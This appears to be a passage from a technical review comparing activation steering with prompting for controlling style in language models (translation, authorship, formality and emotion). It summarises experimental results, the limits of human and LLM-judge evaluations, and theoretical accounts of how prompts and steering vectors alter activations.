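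Kialy and colleagues compared their vector with random features, but not with an instruction to write casually. Random features are the right control for testing whether the model has a shared representation of informality, and the experiment shows that changing the informality features changes the formality of the output. It does not show whether anyone should use them instead of a prompt. The researchers could easily have also asked Gemma to continue each opening in casual Hebrew or Thai. An instruction might well have worked better than the vector, since a short one controlled formality well in translation with Gemma-3-27B. But that model is larger and newer, and choosing between *Sie* and *du* is easier than writing natural slang in Amharic.

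### Translators' style

A literary translator's style is much harder to describe than formal or casual style, which a user can request in one word. In one English version of *Pinocchio*, a character says "The salt water must have done it. The sea plays funny tricks." In another, the same lines are "It must have been the effect of sea-water. The sea makes extraordinary changes." The first is livelier and closer to speech, but that description isn't specific enough to guide a model in translating the next paragraph.

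In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering is useful for styles like these. They used seven books, each in a different language and with two published English translations: *Pinocchio*, *Around the World in Eighty Days*, *The Diary of a Young Girl*, *Beware of Pity*, *Crime and Punishment*, *No Longer Human* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

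Style is measured with a three-way classifier, trained for each book and model to tell apart the two human translators' versions and the model's own translations. The classifiers averaged 86% accuracy on held-out text, compared with 33% for guessing. A method's style score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the intended translator. COMET, a model that scores translation quality, compares each translation with the source and the intended translator's version.

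Every method that needed examples of a translator's work used the same 20 passages:

- Few-shot prompting put all 20 in the prompt.
- For the style guide, GPT-4o compared the 20 passages with other translations and wrote instructions, which then went into the prompt.
- Activation addition used a difference-in-means vector, with the model's own translations as the contrast.
- ReFT, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, trained a small edit to the activations at one layer.
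- SAE steering selected 40 features whose values best revealed which set of examples was in the prompt. It raised the features linked to the intended translator to their average value for that style, and lowered the features linked to the contrast.

The style guide and SAE steering each had two versions. One contrasted the translator with the model's own output ("vs machine" in the table), and the other contrasted the translator with the book's second translator ("vs translator").

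| Method | Gemma 2B, style | Gemma 2B, quality | Gemma 9B, style | Gemma 9B, quality | Llama 8B, style | Llama 8B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Style guide, vs machine | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Style guide, vs translator | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 20 examples | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
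| Activation addition | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| ReFT | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| SAE steering, vs machine | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| SAE steering, vs translator | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The better version of SAE steering scored higher than the few-shot prompt with 20 examples, by 0.03 on the smaller Gemma, 0.04 on the larger one and 0.01 on Llama, with about the same translation quality. On Llama, ReFT and activation addition scored even higher, but their translations were slightly worse than the few-shot prompt's.

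The Gemma margins are probably not just sampling noise. The test has 830 passages with two target translators each, or 1,660 translations per method. If each translation were an independent success or failure, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.015, so the Gemma margins would be about two to two and a half standard errors. However, the test covers only seven books and 14 translators, with one set of 20 examples for each translator. A different choice of books or examples could easily move the averages by a few hundredths.

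Even if the margins are real, they are small. A gain of 0.03 means the classifier attributes three more passages in a hundred to the right translator. All the methods also score far below the 86% that the classifiers achieve on genuine text. When two people tried to tell human from machine translations of *Pinocchio*, they were right only about 60% of the time, so few readers would notice such a difference.

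Some of the improvement was not specific to the intended translator. On Llama, the text from SAE steering against the machine contrast had a total probability of 0.59 of being by either human translator, with 0.31 for the intended one and 0.28 for the other. The features had mainly made the translations look less like a machine's. The difference between the two translators was clearer on the larger Gemma, with 0.33 for the intended one and 0.13 for the other.

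The classifiers may also reward changes in content. A passage from *Dream of the Red Chamber* describes a citron hanging from a bow. The small Gemma model translated this as a plum blossom, and SAE steering against the other translator restored the citron, which appears in both published versions. The classifier then attributed the passage to the intended translator, although the correction had improved the translation's accuracy rather than changed its style.

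SAE steering also had the advantage of being tuned more than the other methods. Scalena and colleagues tried a range of strengths on the small Gemma model and compared style with quality. Up to a strength of 3, the results were close to those of the few-shot prompt. Quality dropped considerably from 10 upwards, and at 150 the model produced nonsense, although in some languages the classifiers were almost certain that a human had written it. They chose a strength of 5. For activation addition they used a strength of 2, which earlier research had recommended, and they tried only one form of each prompt. The margins were so small that prompting might have caught up if they had tried a few other selections of examples.

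The clearest result in the table is that 20 examples worked better than a style guide written from them, on all three models. A guide has to name the habits that matter, and a small model may then overdo them. For the citron passage, the model given the guide wrote "And as he turned his gaze back upon the scene once more", then introduced a poem with "thus spake". The translation still contained the plum blossom, and the classifier still identified it as machine output. Examples show how often a translator uses an old-fashioned phrase and when they leave a sentence plain. A vector or a set of features can preserve some of this information without anyone having to describe it, so steering is a sensible choice for styles that are hard to describe. However, the few-shot prompt has the same advantage, and it produced most of the improvement.

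Since ReFT edits activations, the study includes no method that fine-tunes the weights, so it can't show whether LoRA would have learned more from the same 20 passages. The models' activations suggest that steering and few-shot prompting work in similar ways here, which would help explain their similar scores.

### Individual authors

Later studies have applied the same idea to ordinary writers. StyleVector, the method in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), stores one vector per user. A model writes a neutral response to each prompt the user has already answered, and the vector is the average difference in activations between the user's text and the neutral one. Because both texts answer the same prompt, most of the topic should stay out of the vector, but according to *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), steering methods still have trouble separating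 style from content.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, argue that one vector is too simple to capture an author's style. Their method, A3S, has the model rewrite a sample of the author's writing with one aspect reversed, for example with a different tone or with literal language in place of figurative. Each aspect gives a difference vector. A3S then merges four of these, giving more weight to components that are large and that agree across aspects. For each input, it increases the steering strength until the text begins to break down, then reduces it. This search doesn't use the style scores, so the strength isn't tuned to the test.

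The task was to rewrite a text in another person's style. The table shows results for Reddit comments with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two style columns show similarity to the target author, each measured by a different model. Copying is the overlap in wording with the author's sample, and length is relative to the original comment.

| Method | Style (LUAR) | Style (StyleCAV) | Meaning kept | Copying | Length |
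|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with the sample | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Prompt, style descriptions | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| Prompt, register analysis | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Prompt, same aspects as A3S | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
| One vector per author | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |
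| TinyStyler (trained model) | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |

The simple prompt has the highest LUAR score because it largely copied the sample. A steering vector avoids this weakness of few-shot prompting because the steered model's prompt doesn't contain the author's text.

The other prompts copied much less, but their outputs averaged 13 to 26 times the length of the original. A few very short comments may inflate these averages. Still, prompts that lengthen comments this much are poor baselines, and an instruction to keep the length might have improved them. The comparison on 100 longer texts is fairer, because the register-analysis prompt's outputs there were only 1.25 times as long as the originals. A3S still matched the authors' style better, scoring 0.674 against the prompt's 0.649 on LUAR and 0.715 against 0.612 on StyleCAV. The prompt preserved the meaning better, scoring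 0.926 against 0.863 for A3S.

Tran and colleagues compared A3S with only one trained model, TinyStyler, a small model trained for style transfer. They did not test a version of Qwen fine-tuned with LoRA. On Reddit comments, people preferred A3S to TinyStyler in 114 of the 185 judgments that weren't ties. The study did not ask people to compare A3S with prompting.

They also tested A3S on formality, where they expected it to help less because formality is a single property. Its lead over the prompts shrank, as expected, and it roughly tied with TinyStyler. GPT-4.1 chose A3S in 50% of cases and TinyStyler in 45%. But the task supplied 16 sample sentences to imitate, so it didn't test the simplest alternative, asking for formal English.

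Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, did include LoRA. The task was to write the abstract of a machine-learning paper from an outline, in the style of its first author, with three of that author's other abstracts as examples. All the methods used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A classifier predicted the author of each generated abstract, and an LLM judge compared the abstract with the real one.

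| Method | Known authors, style accuracy (%) | Known authors, preferred to real abstract (%) | New authors, style accuracy (%) | New authors, preferred to real abstract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0 | 97.9 | 22.9 | 97.4 |
| 3 examples | 28.1 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 90.2 |
| LoRA with 3 examples | 49.8 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Difference in means | 34.5 | 94.3 | 26.2 | 95.1 |
| Predicted vector | 35.0 | 89.6 | 28.4 | 87.5 |
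| Predicted LoRA weights | 36.5 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
| Real abstracts | 53.2 | – | 41.5 | – |

The "predicted" methods use a network that reads the three examples and outputs either a steering vector or a set of LoRA weights, so they need no further training for a new author. The "LoRA" row shows results for a single adapter trained on papers by all the known authors, with the examples still in the prompt.

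The classifier partly recognises authors by their topics, so it identified 31% of them even from abstracts written without any author information. Difference in means raised this baseline by 3.5 percentage points, or about seven of the 203 abstracts. LoRA raised it by 18.8 points, or about 38 abstracts, and came close to the score for the real texts.

Three examples in the prompt lowered the score, whereas 20 examples at least doubled it in the translation study. One likely reason is that there were fewer examples. The translation examples also came from the same book as the test passages, so they shared its characters, vocabulary and narrator. Three abstracts of other papers give the model much less to imitate, and scientific conventions leave little room for personal style.

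LoRA's low preference rate is hard to interpret because the judge strongly favours the way language models write. It preferred the model's standard abstracts to the human ones 98% of the time. Any method that makes the output more human would probably lose points with this judge, even if the writing were excellent. But part of the drop is real, because Popp and colleagues found frequent repetitions when they read LoRA's abstracts themselves.

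Difference in means also used more information than the other methods, which had only the three example abstracts. It needed a neutral version of each, which the model wrote from an outline of the paper. Because the vector contrasts human abstracts with the model's own, it may push towards human writing in general, as some of the translation vectors seem to have done. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this. A simple test would be to steer with another author's vector, which should work less well if the vectors capture individual style.

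## What human readers perceive and how far automatic judges can be trusted

Popp and colleagues' LLM judge preferred machine-written abstracts to those written by the papers' authors 98% of the time. Most comparisons of steering with prompting rely on LLM judges or style classifiers. Few studies have used human readers, and the main ones that did were about emotion, not register.

### What readers notice in steered text

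In the largest of these studies, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers. They steered an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 towards six emotions with difference-in-means vectors made from Reddit comments. They added each vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 19 prompts produced a set of 48 texts. Ten people read each set and rated how strongly each text expressed each emotion and how comprehensible it was, each from 0 to 7.

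The table shows average ratings for three of the emotions.

| Steering strength | Anger | Clarity | Disgust | Clarity | Fear | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Readers noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise, whose rating fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, because the texts become harder to understand above it. At that strength, ratings for the other five emotions had risen by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. The loss of clarity at higher strengths varied by emotion. At 0.25, the rating for fear had risen by more than three points and clarity had fallen by about half a point, while for disgust clarity had fallen by more than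 a full point.

Diallo and colleagues' headline effect sizes are a partial eta squared of 0.616 for disgust and 0.042 for surprise. This statistic is the share of variation that one factor accounts for, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The headline figures are easy to misread because the factor is the emotion that the model was steered towards, averaged over all eight strengths, including those that ruin the text. For steering strength itself, the values are 0.291 for disgust and 0.043 for surprise, so disgust still shows a much larger effect.

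Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said rather than what is said, but their sample texts also differ in content. One prompt is for a description of a typical family's day in the 1980s. Without steering, the family has spaghetti and watches television. With steering towards anger, the parents can't afford new clothes or a washing machine, and with steering towards joy, the family spends the afternoon in the park. Some of the anger participants perceived may therefore come from the hardship described. Participants did not rate whether the content had stayed the same.

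The study included texts from the steered and unsteered model, but none from a model prompted to write angrily or joyfully. It shows that people can perceive steering, but not whether they would have found a prompted text angrier, clearer or both.

### People comparing steered and prompted text

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods directly, again for emotion. Five raters each judged 200 pairs of texts, choosing which text expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. The texts came from the best settings the researchers had found for few-shot prompting, two kinds of fine-tuning, adding a vector at two middle layers, and adding vectors at all layers.

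Human readers most often preferred few-shot prompting for emotion, followed by the middle-layer vector. GPT-4o ranked the methods similarly, detecting the target emotion in 87% of outputs from few-shot prompting, 75% from the middle-layer vector and 74% from the better fine-tuning method. The human preferences were more evenly spread than GPT-4o's.

This is the most direct human evidence on the question, but it is limited. The five raters were the paper's own authors, they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they compared weaker and stronger settings of the same method. Readers reliably perceived stronger emotion when a vector's strength increased, which supports the claim that steering gives better control over degree.

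*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports results that partly conflict with this ranking. Its method takes a difference-in-means vector and removes the directions it shares with other concepts. According to an LLM judge, a one-line instruction beat the new vector on AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, by 1.03 to 0.84, but the vector won on emotions, by 89.4 to 76.7 out of 100. The researchers tuned the vector's settings for each concept but did not tune the instruction. They also had 23 people rate 296 outputs from AxBench, and the human ranking matched the judge's. These ratings don't test the judge's result on emotions.

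### Where style classifiers go wrong

Diallo and colleagues compared their readers' ratings with an automatic emotion classifier and found a mean correlation of 0.776, ranging from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. They calculated this from the emotion scores, although their abstract describes it as agreement on text quality. For quality, they report only that the human and automatic ratings begin to fall at about the same steering strength. The same model that wrote the texts also produced the automatic quality ratings.

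Each correlation is calculated from eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. Averaging over readers and prompts removes most of the disagreement about individual texts, and two curves that both rise will correlate strongly even if the classifier is often wrong about single texts. The result supports using the classifier to check whether a stronger vector produces more fear on average, but it is weak evidence that the classifier can pick the more fearful of two texts.

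The classifier did not detect much of the anger that readers perceived. With the anger vector, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Readers perceived more of both emotions. The classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 across the emotions, so a higher disgust score leaves less for anger, whereas readers rated each emotion separately. A benchmark that relied on this classifier would have given the anger vector a low score for effectiveness.

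The opposite error is more worrying for comparisons with prompting. At a strength of 0.35, the classifier's disgust score was close to its maximum, but readers gave the same texts only 2.77 out of 7 for comprehensibility. A toy classifier for casual English shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds 2 points for every "gonna" and turns the total s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

One "gonna" gives a probability of 0.88, and "gonna gonna gonna" gives 0.998. Real classifiers use subtler cues, but they usually learn to separate one kind of normal text from another. If their training data contain no broken text, they don't learn to give it a low score. Strong steering can multiply the cues while making the sentence incoherent, as in the translation experiment, where classifiers gave some of the nonsense a probability close to 1 of being written by a human. Prompted text is seldom this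 incoherent, so a comparison that uses only a style classifier will tend to favour strong steering.

Automatic measures of similarity to an author can disagree with human readers. In a study by Tran and colleagues, the trained model TinyStyler scored well above their steering method on the StyleCAV measure for Reddit comments, but people preferred the steered comments. TinyStyler was built with embeddings trained in much the same way as StyleCAV, which may have raised its score. Its longer comments also gave the measure more text to match. The readers may have been responding to meaning or length as well as style, so their preference doesn't prove that the steered comments were closer to the author's style.

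### Where LLM judges go wrong

An LLM judge can assess meaning and detect broken text, so it avoids some of these errors, but its reliability depends on the task. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge classified steered outputs as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted, and matched a human annotator 94% of the time. Choosing which of two texts shows more of a property is harder. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 between a judge and the majority of three reviewers on such a task, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

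Jørgensen and Hansen asked Danish bachelor students to rate steered texts and compared their scores with an LLM judge's. On some scores, the students rated the texts higher than the judge did. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards a method, but their trial was too small to rule this out.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found outputs that the judge plainly scored wrongly. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, the model wrote about a horse that was ready to eat, and with a "Spain" feature it wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both outputs a concept score of 0. It also gave 0 to a Walt Disney biography steered towards ornithology, in which Disney starts life as a "mousey-looking bird" among finches and sparrows.

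In AxBench, a mistaken zero on any one score makes the total zero. The Disney text got 1 for fluency and 1 for relevance, so a concept score of 2 would have raised its total from 0 to 1.2. The mistake didn't change the Spanish comment's total, because the judge had also given it 0 for relevance. Such errors could lower steering's scores more than prompting's, because steering often brings in things related to a concept, while a prompted model tends to name the concept itself. A judge that makes these errors might also score an essay about slang above a reply written in slang.

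The clearest evidence about register comes from Korean. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for in-car assistants, which have to keep to one speech level. *Hae* is casual, *haeyo* is polite but informal, and *hapsyo* is polite and formal. The sentence ending usually marks the level, much as the choice between *Sie* and *du* does in German. The researchers asked eight LLM judges whether responses kept to the requested level and compared their answers with the majority verdict of three people.

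| Requested level | Judges alone | Judges with a check of endings |
|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Haeyo* | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *Hapsyo* | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The figures are the average share of responses on which the judges agreed with people. Judges often confused the two polite levels. GPT-5-mini agreed with people on only 48% of the *hapsyo* responses. Three other judges scored 39%, the same as a judge that approved every response would, because people approved 21 of the 54. The better judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, reached about 80%.

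The remedy was a simple program that rejects a response if any sentence has an ending from the wrong level. It raised overall agreement from 0.69 to 0.94, though Jeong and colleagues measured the gain on the same examples that had revealed the problem. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But if a steering vector turned *haeyo* into *hapsyo*, a judge that treats politeness as a single quality would miss the vector's main effect. Where grammar marks register, counting the markers is safer than relying on a model's overall rating.

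Judges also have other biases that are unrelated to the target. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies length as a dominant distortion. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that steering studies often rely on a single judge, sometimes from the same model family that supplied the training or test data.

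These biases favour different methods. A preference for longer text would help prompting in Tran and colleagues' experiment, where the prompted rewrites of Reddit comments averaged at least 10 times the original length. A preference for machine-like prose would lower the scores of LoRA models trained on human authors' writing. None of these studies measures how the biases together affect the gap between steering and prompting.

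Judges may also exaggerate differences that people do see. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred Tran and colleagues' steered comments to TinyStyler's in 71% of cases, while people, who read only a sample, preferred them in 62%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o. In both studies the judge and the readers agreed on the winner, so a large lead is more trustworthy than a small one, and many of the differences between prompting and the best steering methods are small.

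### A direct test with readers

A study of register could have one model write a more formal and a more casual version of each of 200 short messages, such as replies to customers. It would compare a carefully written instruction, a few examples, a LoRA adapter and a steering vector, with the last three built from the same texts. Each method would get the same number of tuning attempts, on messages the readers never see. Rewriting fixed messages keeps the content the same, which the prompts in the emotion studies did not do.

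To match the methods on quality, researchers would have one group of readers rate fluency and check each rewrite for lost or added information. They would then set the steering strength so that the steered texts were, on average, as fluent and faithful as the prompted ones. They should not discard individual broken outputs, because that would hide the failures of whichever method fails most often.

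A second group would see two rewrites of the same message in random order, without knowing which method produced either. The question would alternate between "Which is more formal?" and "Which is more casual?" *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* used a similar approach, sometimes asking reviewers to pick the output with more of the target property and sometimes the one with more of its opposite, so they couldn't guess which answer the researchers hoped for. A separate question would ask which version the reader would send, since the most formal text is often not the best one.

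About 200 independent judgments would usually be enough to detect a 60% preference for one method, but a 55% preference would take nearly 800. Several readers should judge each pair, because readers differ a lot. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering, and averaging ten readers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. Because repeated judgments of one pair are not independent, a comparison would also need many different messages.

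To test how well each method controls the degree of formality, researchers could ask readers to order three versions of a message from slightly to very formal. The versions would be made with three vector strengths for steering and three wordings for prompting. Giving all the pairs to an LLM judge as well would show whether it favours one method more than readers do.

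## What model activations show about how prompts and steering vectors work

Readers can judge whether a steered text is more formal than a prompted one, but not why. The model's activations are more likely to show why, because steering and prompting both change them. An instruction such as "Answer formally" does not change the model's weights and affects the reply only through the activations the model computes.

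### Measuring what a prompt adds

Heyman and Vandeputte treat an instruction as an edit to the activations and measure it by subtraction. They let the model write a response with the instruction in the prompt. Then they run that same response through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. At token i of the response, the difference is

Δᵢ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

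The response is identical in both runs, so the difference in activations at each token, Δᵢ, comes entirely from the instruction. Adding Δᵢ at every token of the run without the instruction would reproduce the activations of the run with it. In this sense, prompting is activation steering with a different vector for each token.

The size of Δᵢ varies greatly from token to token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv at every token. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B is instructed to be sycophantic and a user complains that holidays have become too commercial. The instruction changes the activations most at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, and very little at many other tokens.

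The instruction's contribution also varies by layer, and in some layers it adds almost nothing after the first few tokens of the question. For eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering was either the last one where the instruction made a large contribution or the one right after it. This may be why steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

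A prompt would be equivalent to an ordinary steering vector at a given layer if all the differences Δᵢ had the same direction and the same size. The measurements show that their sizes differ. A shared direction is more plausible, at least for a simple trait, so Heyman and Vandeputte assume a single direction and let the strength vary.

### Models trained to imitate prompts

Their replacement for the prompt calculates a strength from each activation h:

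h′ = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Training sets the direction v, the weights w and the constant b, but the user still chooses α. In the toy example from the first section, v was (2, 0, −1) and h was (1, 1, 1). With w = (1, 0, 0), b = −0.5 and α = 1, the strength is 0.5 and the new activation is (2, 1, 0.5), as before. If the first entry of h is 0.2 instead, w·h + b is negative, so the activation doesn't change.

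Heyman and Vandeputte trained this edit in two ways. One minimises the squared distance between the edited activations and the prompted ones, at the edited layer and every later layer. The other maximises the probability of the prompted response, without matching activations. For persona traits, the model itself generated the training responses, up to 1,000 per trait, and the researchers discarded those that were incoherent or lacked the trait. The edit is therefore trained only on responses where the prompt worked, so it may outperform the prompt.

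The table compares difference in means and prompting with the versions trained to match activations. The persona columns give an LLM judge's average rating (0 to 100) for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, at the steering strength where steered text is as coherent as prompted text. The AxBench columns give that benchmark's score (0 to 2) at layer 20.

| Method | Persona, Llama 3B | Persona, Llama 8B | Persona, Qwen 7B | AxBench, Gemma 2B | AxBench, Gemma 9B |
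|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

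The full replacement scores higher than the prompt in every column, but only by about a point on the two Llama models. On AxBench with the 9B model, the concept rating rises from 1.06 to 1.20 and relevance falls from 1.86 to 1.74, a smaller trade-off than on the 2B model.

Editing every layer accounts for more of the gain than varying the strength, which Heyman and Vandeputte emphasise. With edits at every layer, a constant strength does nearly as well as a varying one on the persona traits and slightly better on the smaller Llama. Varying the strength matters more when only one layer is edited, although it made no difference in that case on AxBench with the 9B model.

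Comparing activations helps explain why constant edits can do so well. Heyman and Vandeputte measure how far a method's shift in activations is from the prompt's shift, then divide that distance by the size of the prompt's shift. A perfect imitation scores 0, and no steering scores 1. At the layer where it is added, a single constant vector scores above 1, so it leaves the activations further from the prompted ones than doing nothing would. The score drops below 1 in later layers, which evidently turn the uniform shift into something more like the prompt's uneven one.

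The full replacement produces activations even closer to those of the original prompt. For sycophancy on the smaller Llama, they were closer from layer 10 onwards than the activations from a differently worded instruction for the same trait.

### Instructions that one direction can't carry

Imitation worked less well on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or in a set number of sections. The next table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction. The steering methods in the table were trained on the probability of the response, which usually worked better than matching activations.

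| Instructions | Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Constant strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| All | Varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All | Varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| All | Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Without a number or wording to fill in | Varying strength, all layers | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
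| Without a number or wording to fill in | Prompt | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |

Part of the prompt's advantage comes from details that the vector doesn't encode. A prompt can specify two sections or three, but a vector trained on "multiple sections" doesn't include the number. When Heyman and Vandeputte removed five instruction types with such details, the replacement beat the prompt on three of the four models.

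The prompt still outperformed steering on Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four models at following instructions, so missing details can't fully explain the gap. For several instruction types, training to match the prompted activations hardly reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction per layer can't reproduce the prompt's effect in these cases, and suggest trying several directions.

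The constant vector scored very low, but α stayed at 1 throughout this test, and a higher strength might have helped. Even so, a register vector would probably have trouble with an instruction like "Use *du* with Anna and *Sie* with her father". Unlike "Write formally", which names one property of the whole text, this instruction depends on who is speaking to whom, and no fixed direction for formality contains that information.

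### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of why examples and vectors have similar effects. Both change the probability that the model in effect assigns to a latent concept, such as "this speaker is a narcissist". They call this probability the model's belief. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept are the log-odds before any evidence plus a term for the evidence. In the theory, examples add evidence and a steering vector shifts the starting point:

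log(p / (1 − p)) = b + sα + gNᵏ

Here p is the probability of answering in line with the concept, N is the number of examples and α is the steering strength. The other four numbers come from fitting the formula to each dataset. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example counts for less.

Suppose b = −4, s = 2, g = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, p is about 2% with no examples and reaches 50% with 16 examples. Steering with α = 1 reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% to 4, and α = −1 raises it to 36.

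The formula predicts that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as Nᵏ grows, and another as steering strength grows. It also predicts that the two effects add up in log-odds, so researchers can calculate how many examples a given strength replaces. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes/no questions about five personas that chat models normally avoid, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, using up to 128 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths not used to fit the formula correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples needed to reach 50%, the correlation was 0.97. Results on Qwen and Gemma models were similar, and the fit was just as good on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

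The experiments did not cover written instructions, but earlier figures for Llama 2 13B Chat allow a rough check of whether the effects of a system prompt and a steering vector add in log-odds. For corrigibility, adding their separate effects predicts a probability of 0.93 for the two together, which matches what Panickssery and colleagues measured. The prediction fails for refusal, because adding the vector to the system prompt slightly reduced refusal.

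The belief formula also accounts for the small effect of steering Mistral towards formal text. The model already wrote formally, and a given shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is already close to 100%. A shift of 2, for example, raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 98% only to 99.7%. Steering also made the text less fluent, which the formula does not cover.

The theory is less well supported for whole texts than for single answers. Nearly all the tests measure the probability of "Yes" or "No" at one token, so they don't test whether a vector steers later words too strongly. Very strong steering brought the answers back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, and for some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula's good fit also doesn't show whether steering changes a prior or supplies a fixed amount of evidence, because both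 would add the same constant.

### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that context has the same effect as a temporary edit to the weights. In each layer, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a weight matrix W processes the result. Let attention's output at some token be a without the context and a + δ with it. The same result follows without the context if W changes by

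ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). This ΔW is one column multiplied by one row, like LoRA at rank 1. In standard models, where each layer adds its result to a running total, the exact replacement also includes an added vector, which resembles a steering vector.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let a = (2, 0) and δ = (1, 1). Then both rows of ΔW are (0.5, 0), and ΔW times a is (1, 1), as required. At another token, where a = (0, 2), the same ΔW gives (0, 0), and the context's effect is lost. Each token needs its own update, so in general no fixed update can replace a prompt exactly.

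The equation follows from algebra, so it holds for any context, even in an untrained network. In a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations agreed to about a millionth. This confirms the derivation but isn't evidence about style. It is more useful to know how much accuracy a fixed approximation loses. They tried one on a single-layer regression model, and it became more accurate as they calculated it from more queries.

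*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) applies the approximation to a real chat model, Gemma 3 1B. It shows that the single vector that replaces all the token-by-token differences δᵢ with the smallest total squared error is their average. This is a justification for difference in means, provided the average compares the same texts with and without the instruction.

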